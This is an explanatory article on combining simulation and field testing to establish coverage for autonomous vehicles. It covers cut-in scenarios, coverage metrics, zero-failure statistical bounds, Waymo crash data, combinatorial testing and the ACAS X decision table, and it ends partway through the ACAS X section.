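# Combining simulation and field testing to establish coverage of autonomous system behaviour

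## What do simulation testing, field testing and coverage mean?

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a delivery drone or a warehouse robot, acts without a person steering it from moment to moment. Its developers need to know how it will behave in far more situations than they could stage, and they have two main ways to find out. In simulation testing, they run the system, or part of it, against a computer model of its surroundings. In field testing, they run the real system in its real operating conditions rather than on a closed track. Coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions, scenarios or behaviours that the testing has exercised. Most work on combining the two methods concerns self-driving vehicles.

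An automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a slower car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead, so the automated car has to brake. This manoeuvre, called a cut-in, is one of three that *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lists as critical. The regulation governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane for long stretches without input from the driver. In the other two manoeuvres, the car ahead suddenly leaves the lane or suddenly slows down. For cut-ins, the regulation compares the system with a simulated "competent and careful" human driver. In one version, this driver notices the other car once it has strayed more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and needs 0.6 seconds more to reach nearly full braking force.

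Suppose the other car is doing 40 km/h and moves across quickly. The gap then shrinks by 5.6 m every second, and by 6.4 m in total before the benchmark driver starts braking. If the gap is 12 m at first, the driver can slow to the other car's speed with about 2 m to spare, so an automated car must avoid the collision too. If it is 8 m, only 1.6 m remains when braking starts and the cars touch before the brakes reach full force, so the collision counts as unpreventable by human standards.

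### From the operating envelope to a single test

The operational design domain (ODD), also called the operating envelope, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Lane keeping systems under the UN regulation may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the limit is now 130 km/h. Within those bounds, each manufacturer declares its own ODD, with limits on weather, time of day and so on. The ODD may exclude heavy snow, for example, but it will include cut-ins.

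The state space is much larger. It contains every combination of conditions that the system and its surroundings can be in. For the cut-in, it includes the position and speed of both cars, the wetness of the road, the angle of the sun and the dirt on a camera lens. Even ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. The German research project PEGASUS sorted a vehicle's surroundings into six layers, which *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes as the shape of the road; its fixtures and traffic rules; temporary changes such as roadworks; everything that moves; the weather and light; and the data that the vehicle receives.

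A scenario is a situation that unfolds over time, so it is a path through this space. Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail, because experts discussing hazards want sentences, while a test rig needs exact, machine-readable values. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) made this point in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* and proposed three levels: functional, logical and concrete. A fourth level, the abstract scenario, grew out of work on formal logic and was first defined in 2021, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025).

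A functional scenario describes a situation in words, for example "on a two-lane motorway, a slower car cuts in ahead of the automated car". An abstract scenario turns that description into constraints that a computer can check. The other car must start in the adjacent lane and later be in the automated car's lane and in front of it, but the constraints don't specify how it gets there. A logical scenario names the parameters and gives each a range, for example a gap of 5 to 40 m and a sideways speed of 0.5 to 2 m/s. It can also include conditions (the other car must be the slower one) and probabilities for the values. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and it is the only kind that can run as a test. For example, the automated car drives at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, with a gap of 8 m and a sideways speed of 1 m/s.

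A continuous range holds infinitely many values, so one logical scenario can yield any number of concrete ones, and testers have to choose which to run. Menzel and colleagues noted that the standard techniques, such as testing the boundary values of each range, produce tests systematically but give no way to tell when coverage is meaningful. More recently, Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more from a small number of tests. They ran cut-in tests and used the second driver model in the UN regulation to grade the preventable cases by difficulty.

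The choice of parameters can also distort results. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes a cut-in with three numbers: the initial gap, the automated car's speed and the ratio of the two cars' speeds. It leaves out how fast the other car moves sideways. This omission can matter. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared simplified cut-ins with the fuller originals and found that the versions with an instantaneous lane change raised many false alarms, because they gave the automated car less time to react. Testers could therefore cover every combination of three such numbers and still represent real cut-ins poorly.

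The term "concrete scenario" is also ambiguous, which matters when comparing a simulated test with a real one. It can mean the specification written before a run, which gives the starting positions and the instructions for each vehicle, or the full record of what happened. Two driving systems given the same specification will leave different records if one brakes early and the other late. A field recording is a concrete scenario only in the sense of a record. To find its simulated counterpart, engineers must either work backwards from the recorded motion to the parameters that would produce it or check the recording against the constraints of an abstract scenario. Neurohr and colleagues consider the first approach hard when the vehicles' behaviour is unknown. They recommend abstract scenarios for recognising cases in recordings and logical scenarios for generating tests.

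### What coverage counts

Engineers talk about coverage of at least three different things: the conditions they put into a test, the internal states the system reaches, and the behaviour it shows.

Measures of the first kind count conditions or scenarios. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), for instance, situation coverage is the proportion of all the situations the software could conceivably encounter that a test set has included. The arithmetic is usually a plain fraction. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, divides each dimension into bins and computes

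$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{admissible bins that the tests hit}}{\text{all admissible bins}}.$$

Suppose testers sort cut-ins into eight bands of gap and five of closing speed, which makes 40 bins. If their tests land in 30 of those bins, coverage is 75%. This figure depends on how the testers choose the bands. If each of the 30 bins holds a single test, splitting every gap band in two halves the coverage to 37.5%, although the tests are the same.

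Internal coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where it means the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have executed. Neural networks have few branches to count, so *DeepTest* (2017) instead used neuron coverage, roughly the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate, and generated inputs for driving networks to increase it. Neuron coverage proved to be a weak measure. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) reports that test sets with full neuron coverage are easy to find, and a network that has passed one can still fail on trivially altered inputs. Internal coverage, however it is counted, also can't reveal logic that is missing from the program. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* gives the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If the developers never wrote any logic for that situation, there is no unexecuted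 line of code to alert testers to it.

Behaviour coverage concerns what the vehicle did, such as braking gently, braking hard, handing control back to the driver or striking the other car. Twenty cut-ins, each with a different gap, may all end in gentle braking, which raises coverage of conditions but barely raises coverage of behaviour. Testers can therefore count behaviours only after the run. *WM-Cov* keeps separate scores for operating conditions, interactions, behaviours and failure modes, and also counts pairs of them, since driving failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour.

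Many published figures belong to none of these kinds. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 26 publications and found that 12 used requirements coverage (the share of written requirements that the tests have checked), eight used scenario coverage and six used situation coverage. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a figure of 95% coverage without knowing what was on the list of things to cover. *Autonomics* (2019) says that coverage should at least measure the states of both the system and its environment, and warns that even then the fraction covered is not enough.

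### What is real on each test platform

A concrete scenario can run on several platforms, which differ in how much of the test is real.

| Platform | Real | Modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Pure software | The driving software, or part of it | Sensors, vehicle, road, traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the on-board computer, sometimes also sensors or brake units | Vehicle motion, road, traffic |
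| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, on a test bench or an empty track | Traffic and often the scenery, fed in as signals |
| Closed track | Car, road surface, weather | Other road users, played by dummies or by drivers following a script |
| Open road | Everything | Nothing |

The first row covers very different kinds of simulation. Simon Burton, a safety director at the car-parts supplier Bosch, distinguished three uses in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). One reproduces the physics of a sensor, such as how a radar signal passes through various materials. Another feeds synthetic video to the software that interprets camera images. The third skips perception and gives the decision-making software an abstract description of the traffic. In a cut-in test of this third kind, the software receives the other car's distance and speed, such as 8 m and 40 km/h. The test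 can show that the car under test brakes too late, but not that its camera would miss the other car against a low sun.

Further down the table, testers replace models with real things and lose control over events. On the open road, they cannot produce an 8 m cut-in on demand, and arranging one would endanger other people. Burton therefore assigns rare edge cases and dangerous scenarios to simulation, analysis and component tests, and expects real-world tests to catch problems that occur often or that emerge only when all the components work together. Every entry in the right-hand column is also a possible source of the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real case. This gap is one reason regulators want tests on several platforms. A proposed UN global regulation on automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require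 manufacturers to validate their systems in virtual, track and real-world tests.

### Which cases fail, and how often

None of the definitions so far involves frequency. The ODD fixes which scenarios are possible, and a coverage figure records which of them the tests have reached, but an 8 m cut-in may happen daily or once in a car's lifetime. The missing piece is the operational profile, the probability with which each scenario occurs in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, take the idea from software reliability engineering and use it to define the failure probability per scenario:

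$$\theta = \int_{D} I(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here *D* is the space of all concrete scenarios in the ODD, and *x* is one of them. The indicator *I(x)* is 1 if the system fails in *x* and 0 otherwise. The profile *p(x)* is the weight of *x* in real use, meaning how common it is. The formula adds up the weights of all the scenarios in which the system fails, which gives the probability that it fails in one scenario drawn at random from real operation.

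A system's failure probability depends on where and how it is used. Suppose a car fails in every cut-in that leaves it less than 9 m of room, and in no other scenario. In a city where 2 in every 10,000 scenarios are of that kind, its failure probability is 0.0002 per scenario. In a second city, where drivers leave more room and such cut-ins are a tenth as common, the same car has a failure probability of 0.00002.

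The failure probability also depends on what counts as failure. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* tested several driver models on the same 3,620 simulated cut-ins. One model, based on the UN regulation, had 349 collisions but 2,249 failures when the criterion was time to collision. A second had 266 collisions but only 157 failures on time to collision. For one car following another, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed (1.4 seconds in the 8 m case above). Anyone who quotes a failure probability therefore has to state the criterion. The formula also assumes that a given scenario always ends the same way. Where sensor noise or other drivers' reactions can change the outcome, *I(x)* has to become a probability between 0 and 1.

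The two halves of the integral correspond to two ways of testing. Systematic testing explores *I(x)* by finding which cases fail. A tester who runs a regular grid of 1,000 cut-ins and sees 40 failures learns which kinds of cut-in the car handles badly. The 4% failure rate does not estimate *θ*, because the grid tests 5 m and 40 m gaps equally often, and they are not equally common in real traffic. Sampled operation measures how often failures happen by taking scenarios as they arise in use. The share that end in failure estimates *θ* directly, but a very long run of ordinary driving may contain no 8 m cut-in.

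Both approaches can use a simulator or a real vehicle, because "systematic" describes how testers pick the cases, not the platform they run them on. In Zhao and colleagues' account, chosen scenarios can run in a simulator, on a proving ground or on public roads, and the miles in a mileage-based test can be real or simulated. A simulator that draws its gaps and speeds at the frequencies found in recorded traffic is sampling operation, or at least a model of it. A driver who repeats the 8 m cut-in on a closed track is testing systematically with a real car.

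For the same reason, full coverage does not measure the residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and repair. Zhao and colleagues point out that even at 100% coverage on some criterion, the probability of a crash in a random scenario is still unknown, because the criterion does not account for how often scenarios occur. Systematic tests can contribute to an estimate of *θ* if testers add that information. For each logical scenario, they need the probability of failure, weighted by how often its cases occur in real use, and the share of real operation that the scenario makes up. If the logical scenarios divide up the whole ODD without overlapping, multiplying these two numbers for each scenario and adding the results gives *θ*.

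## How much can field testing show, and what does it miss?

Estimating a failure probability from field testing is difficult because it requires so much testing. A system good enough for public roads fails so rarely that a test may end before the first failure, and testers then have to work out what they can infer about the failure probability from a test with no failures.

### The zero-failure bound

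Suppose a car completes *n* scenarios, drawn independently from its operational profile, without failing. If its failure probability per scenario were *p*, the chance of such a run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a failure probability of *p* or more, at the usual 95% confidence level, once that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

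The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A car that fails each scenario with probability *p* would average three failures in 3/*p* scenarios, and would have about a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure.

The car in the earlier example failed in 2 of every 10,000 scenarios in one city. To show that a repaired version fails less often, testers need 15,000 scenarios in a row without a failure. In the second city, where the dangerous cut-ins were a tenth as common, they need 150,000.

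The 95% confidence level means that a car with a failure probability of *p* or worse would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular car is safe. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the 3 in the formula to 4.6. If the level stays at 95% but the car fails once during the run, the 3 increases to 4.7.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of future use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that testers notice every failure. All of these conditions are hard to meet in a real fleet.

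### How many miles it takes

Field testing can be measured in miles instead of scenarios. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

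That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record and gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, testers have to see some deaths. The random error in a count of *x* events is roughly √*x*, so an estimate accurate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Testers who want to show that a car is better than human drivers need a distance that depends on how much better it is. Kalra and Paddock used

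$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2$$

where λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ the car's true rate. The two constants give 95% confidence and 80% power, meaning that a car with that true rate would pass the test four times in five. For a car with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, *n* comes to 11 billion miles. For one with 5% fewer, it is 215 billion.

Less severe outcomes need far less driving, because they happen more often:

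| What testers want to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. However, the billions of miles in the last row are for a car only slightly safer than human drivers. A safer car would need fewer miles to show that it is better than human drivers, but more miles to estimate its death rate precisely. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, the same test would need about 580 million miles, calculated with exact counts because the numbers are so small. Estimating that lower rate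 to within 20% would take 44 billion miles.

### Why the problem is older than robotaxis

Aviation faced a more extreme version of this problem decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

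They then worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a system has run for *t₀* hours without failing. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λt). The observer doesn't know λ and so has to average over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the clean record. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the result is

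$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

This probability is one half when *t* equals *t₀*, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

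An observer may start with a more favourable belief, but then the belief does most of the work. In one of their examples, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand. That assessor essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. (Later work on conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable belief that fits what the assessor can justify.)

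Such confidence has to come from evidence other than the test, and Littlewood and Strigini found each source of it too weak by itself. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, an observer without prior knowledge should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten perfect projects, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one falls short. Backup software written by a separate team helps less than one might hope, because inputs that make one version fail tend to be hard for the other too. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than one kind, but in Littlewood and Strigini's judgement not dramatically more.

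Testing and repairing also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those left behind cause failures only rarely. Between the 40th and the 130th recorded failure of one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 time units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. A repair can also add a new fault, and the study of these records found no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time again.

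In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini said that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though other writers often credit them with one. Cheap computing had moved the limit, they said, by making very long simulated tests possible. They noted that with enough simulated hours, the doubt shifts from the number of trials to whether the test set-up and the rule for what counts as a pass can be trusted.

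### What robotaxi fleets have shown so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles. That project became the robotaxi company Waymo. According to Waymo's public data hub, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier, a figure obtained by adding Waymo's city totals. The fleet now drives more than twice as far in a quarter as the imagined 100 cars would in a year.

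The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Their crash reports are hard to compare directly because companies have to report even small crashes to the federal road-safety agency, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore took the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and read each remaining account to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

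IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% of which the researchers judged likely to be police-reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes.

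Random variation cannot explain a gap of that size, since with 64 crashes it puts Waymo's rate between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles. How the researchers read the accounts is a bigger source of doubt, because other readers might have classified some crashes differently. But the researchers would have to have missed two out of every three reportable Waymo crashes to erase the gap. People also fail to report about half of all crashes, so the human figure is too low, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

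The results are less solid for individual cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied. They could not calculate a rate for Waymo's former competitor Cruise, which had 50 likely police-reportable crashes, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

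### Which severities the mileage can settle

Waymo's own comparison uses five times as much driving as the IIHS study and sorts crashes by severity. The next table combines Waymo's published rates and reductions with the national death rate from Kalra and Paddock. The counts are approximate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
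| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,020 | 180 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 437 | 80 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |
| Deaths | 0.0109 (all US roads, 2013) | 3 | No separate figure |

The results in the first three rows are well supported. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but even without that correction, Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate. It did not adjust the human rate for serious injuries. Three serious crashes could be luck for a fleet that averages eight over that distance, but not for one that averages 58.

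Results based on few crashes are weaker evidence. For the Atlanta area, the hub shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

The row for deaths shows the limit that Kalra and Paddock described. Drivers at the national rate would cause about three deaths over this distance, which is the expected number behind the zero-failure bound. So even a record with no deaths would only just match the human rate at 95% confidence, and one death would raise the distance needed to 435 million miles. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for city streets. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately. It cites instead a simulation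 of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

When Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than the average US driver. The fleet has since grown so fast that this estimate no longer holds. If Waymo's death rate is 80% below the national one, at its spring 2026 pace it would reach the necessary 580 million miles around the end of 2027. Until then, the claim that its cars prevent deaths is a reasonable inference from serious injuries rather than a measurement.

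### Who the human driver is

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi, driving on good roads in mild conditions, with a human average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and twenty-year-old cars without modern safety features.

Waymo replies that its comparison measures the change from today's roads, which include those drivers and cars. It uses crash data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, addresses the objection about old cars more directly. It compared insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so vehicle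 age explains very little of the difference.

No comparable answer exists for attentive, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers cover a wide range of crash types. The group Impact NYC nevertheless reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the finding. Because Waymo has so few serious crashes, a small change in the counting method for either fleet can greatly change the ratio between their serious-crash rates.

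The number of injury crashes is also lower because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo concedes that this accounts for part of the benefit, but points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which one fires are down by the same 82%. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain much of the result.

### Roads, weather and cities outside the sample

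A field record covers only the operation it came from. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a separate result, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. It also can't adjust for the time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. TechSpot notes that a higher share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, even though Waymo's cars have sensors that don't need light. That may only mean that robotaxis do more of their driving at night, and the share can't be turned into a crash rate without the hours driven in the dark.

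In 2026, Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis because cars had driven into freeway construction zones, TechSpot reports. Good results on city streets did not reveal this problem, because a count restricted to surface streets includes no freeway construction zones. The difficulty extends beyond Waymo, as *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) calls work zones a persistent failure mode for commercial driving systems.

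A growing fleet meets unfamiliar situations even where the rules and roads stay the same. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects new problems with every tenfold increase in fleet size, because events that 10 cars rarely meet become regular for 100. Littlewood and Strigini's even-odds result implies that if a fleet has driven 271 million miles without a particular kind of failure, and nothing else is known about that failure, there is an even chance that it will happen within the next 271 million. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, that distance takes about 16 months, and a faster-growing fleet would cover it sooner.

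### Software that changes during the count

The zero-failure bound assumes that the system does not change during the test. Koopman (2025) begins a list of objections to mileage calculations in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* with software updates, which may happen every week and could each invalidate earlier experience.

Even Waymo, which drives about 3.9 million miles a week, cannot build up much evidence on a version that lasts only a week. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, that distance is just enough to show that a version matches the human injury rate, provided nobody gets hurt. At Waymo's current rate, two or three crashes with an injury happen over that distance, so a typical week would not pass the test. Developers cannot gather enough evidence about deaths from a single version unless they can justify carrying over evidence from earlier ones.

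Waymo defends pooling the miles driven by different versions of its software. It argues that researchers did the same for automatic emergency braking, often combining several manufacturers' systems, and that splitting the miles would weaken every comparison. It adds that recent software accounts for most of the miles because the fleet is growing. Pooling works well for measuring the service's effect on crashes so far, but it doesn't show that next week's release is safe, and Waymo doesn't claim that it does. The company approves each release through separate tests and acceptance criteria, then uses the crash record to check that process. Waymo and its critics agree that past miles alone cannot clear new software, even if their rhetoric suggests otherwise.

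### Events that strike many cars at once

Robotaxis in one fleet share software, maps and a control centre, so the same event can stop many of them together, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, robotaxis halted and blocked junctions. Koopman lists this among the risks that robotaxis impose on other people when they act to reduce their own risk.

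For events like a city-wide power cut, the number of miles driven is almost irrelevant, because a thousand cars caught in the same power cut amount to something close to one trial. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one such power cut in ten would paralyse a fleet, the fleet would have to keep working through 29 in a row. No city has power cuts often enough for that, and the outcome would still depend on which software was running each time.

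Crash statistics may entirely miss the harm a stopped robotaxi causes. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. It therefore includes another car hitting a stopped robotaxi, but not two drivers colliding while steering around it or a fire engine arriving late because the robotaxi blocked its way.

### Dangerous behaviour without a crash

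On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin drove past a stopped school bus with its red lights on and stop signs extended, as did three human drivers. The case is on file with the US National Transportation Safety Board. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a remote human assistant was asked whether this was a school bus with active signals, and classes the incident as triggered by the assistant. Field testing therefore covers remote assistants as well as the car, and their mistakes can contribute to failures on the road. Waymo says that an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with good industry practice.

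A crash count includes such an episode only if the car hits someone. Koopman argues more broadly that averages can hide what he calls risk hot spots, patterns of harm with something in common. He imagines that automation cuts annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that all the remaining victims are children hit on crossings by speeding cars that ran a red light. Few people would accept that result, despite the much better average. He therefore wants robotaxis to meet several separate conditions, including a good overall crash rate, no increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, and compliance with traffic rules.

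Waymo's figures show no sign of a shift in risk towards people outside the car. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The improvement is smallest for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169. These figures are stronger evidence against a hidden group of victims than against the complaint about behaviour, because passing a school bus is dangerous even when no child steps out.

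Testers can learn more from field driving by recording near misses and traffic violations as well as crashes, since near misses and violations happen far more often. They still have to wait for the situations to arise. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road", and gives this as a reason for testing rare events in simulation before the cars encounter them in traffic.

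## How much of the state space can simulation cover?

Testers can simulate rare situations, such as an 8 m cut-in, whenever they want, but they still have to decide how many cases to run. If they describe a scenario with ten parameters, including the gap, the closing speed and the wetness of the road, and allow each parameter five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, concrete scenarios. At a minute and a half per run, one computer would need about 28 years to run them all.

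### Covering combinations of a few factors

Combinatorial testing, also called *t*-way testing, reduces this number by covering only the combinations of values within each set of *t* parameters. In pairwise testing (*t* = 2), every value of each parameter must occur at least once with every value of each other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test sets all ten parameters and therefore covers 45 combinations, so in principle 25 tests could be enough.

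With ten parameters, testers need more than that minimum of 25 tests. A set of 25 can cover every pair of values only if no pair repeats, so any two tests may agree on one parameter at most. Each test shares its value of any given parameter with four others, so ten parameters would require 40 other tests. Only 24 exist, which limits 25 tests to six parameters. Colbourn, Kéri and Rivas Soriano call a set that covers every combination equally often an orthogonal array, and the more general kind, which allows uneven repeats, a covering array. The smallest possible size of a covering array is generally unknown, according to NIST, the US standards laboratory. But *Combinatorial Testing* reports that 45 tests can cover all pairs for 20 parameters with five values each. The same number is therefore enough for ten parameters, and would take just over an hour to run.

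The cost rises steeply with the size of the groups:

| Parameters taken together | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| All 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The last column gives lower bounds, and real test sets are larger. Even so, covering all groups of six might take only a small fraction of the full 9.8 million runs.

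NIST's *Autonomous Systems* recommends measuring how many combinations of inputs, such as lighting, rain and road markings, have been tested for self-driving cars, because the usual standard for life-critical aviation software does not suit them. That standard requires tests to show that each condition in a program's decisions independently affects the outcome, and a neural network has no written decisions to test this way. NIST also offers a tool that measures how many t-way combinations an existing set of tests covers and lists the ones it misses.

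The argument for testing only small groups of factors is empirical. NIST says that all or nearly all failures in its own and others' research involved no more than six factors, so testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations can provide high assurance. Part of the evidence comes from software failures in 15 years of medical-device recalls, according to an SBA Research tutorial (2019). Testing only pairs may not be enough, since LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairwise testing could identify between 50% and 97% of software faults in various studies.

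Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) concede that nobody can know in advance how many conditions must coincide to trigger every fault in a system. They suggest using the failure history of similar systems and testing combinations slightly larger than any that have caused a failure so far. Automated driving has a much shorter history than medical software, and its faults may differ. A neural network can respond to thousands of pixels at once, and recall records for conventional software don't show how few factors can make a network fail.

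Coverage depends heavily on the choice of parameters, as an example from NIST shows. A car in autonomous mode hit a white truck against a brightly lit sky, and NIST attributes the fatal crash to a rare combination of the truck's colour, height and angle with the brightness of the sky. If each of these four factors has five values, there are 625 combinations, and a set of 45 pairwise tests can cover at most 45 of them, or 7%. Four-way tests would cover them all, but only if somebody had already listed the colour and height of trucks as parameters.

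The failure must also be observable when the right combination occurs. If the simulated car has already braked for a queue of traffic, the test may not reveal that it would have failed to detect the truck. The order of events can matter too, so Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak want measures of test adequacy to include sequences of inputs as well as combinations.

Experiments on driving software give combinatorial testing some support. In a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, which NIST quotes, three-way tests found every type of fault under study, while random testing and automated searches for failures did not always find them all.

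### Checking every entry in an aircraft's decision table

Engineers can examine every case if a system looks up its decisions in a finite table. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses such a table. It warns pilots about other aircraft and gives vertical instructions such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 ft/min". Its designers computed a score for each instruction in each state of an encounter, weighing the chance of a near collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. In flight, the system interpolates between nearby table entries and picks the instruction with the best score.

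*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives the dimensions of one version of the table. It has 101 horizontal distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles of approach, 45 height differences, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 33 values for the previous instruction and the pilot's response to it. Multiplying these numbers gives 648,591,384,375 states.

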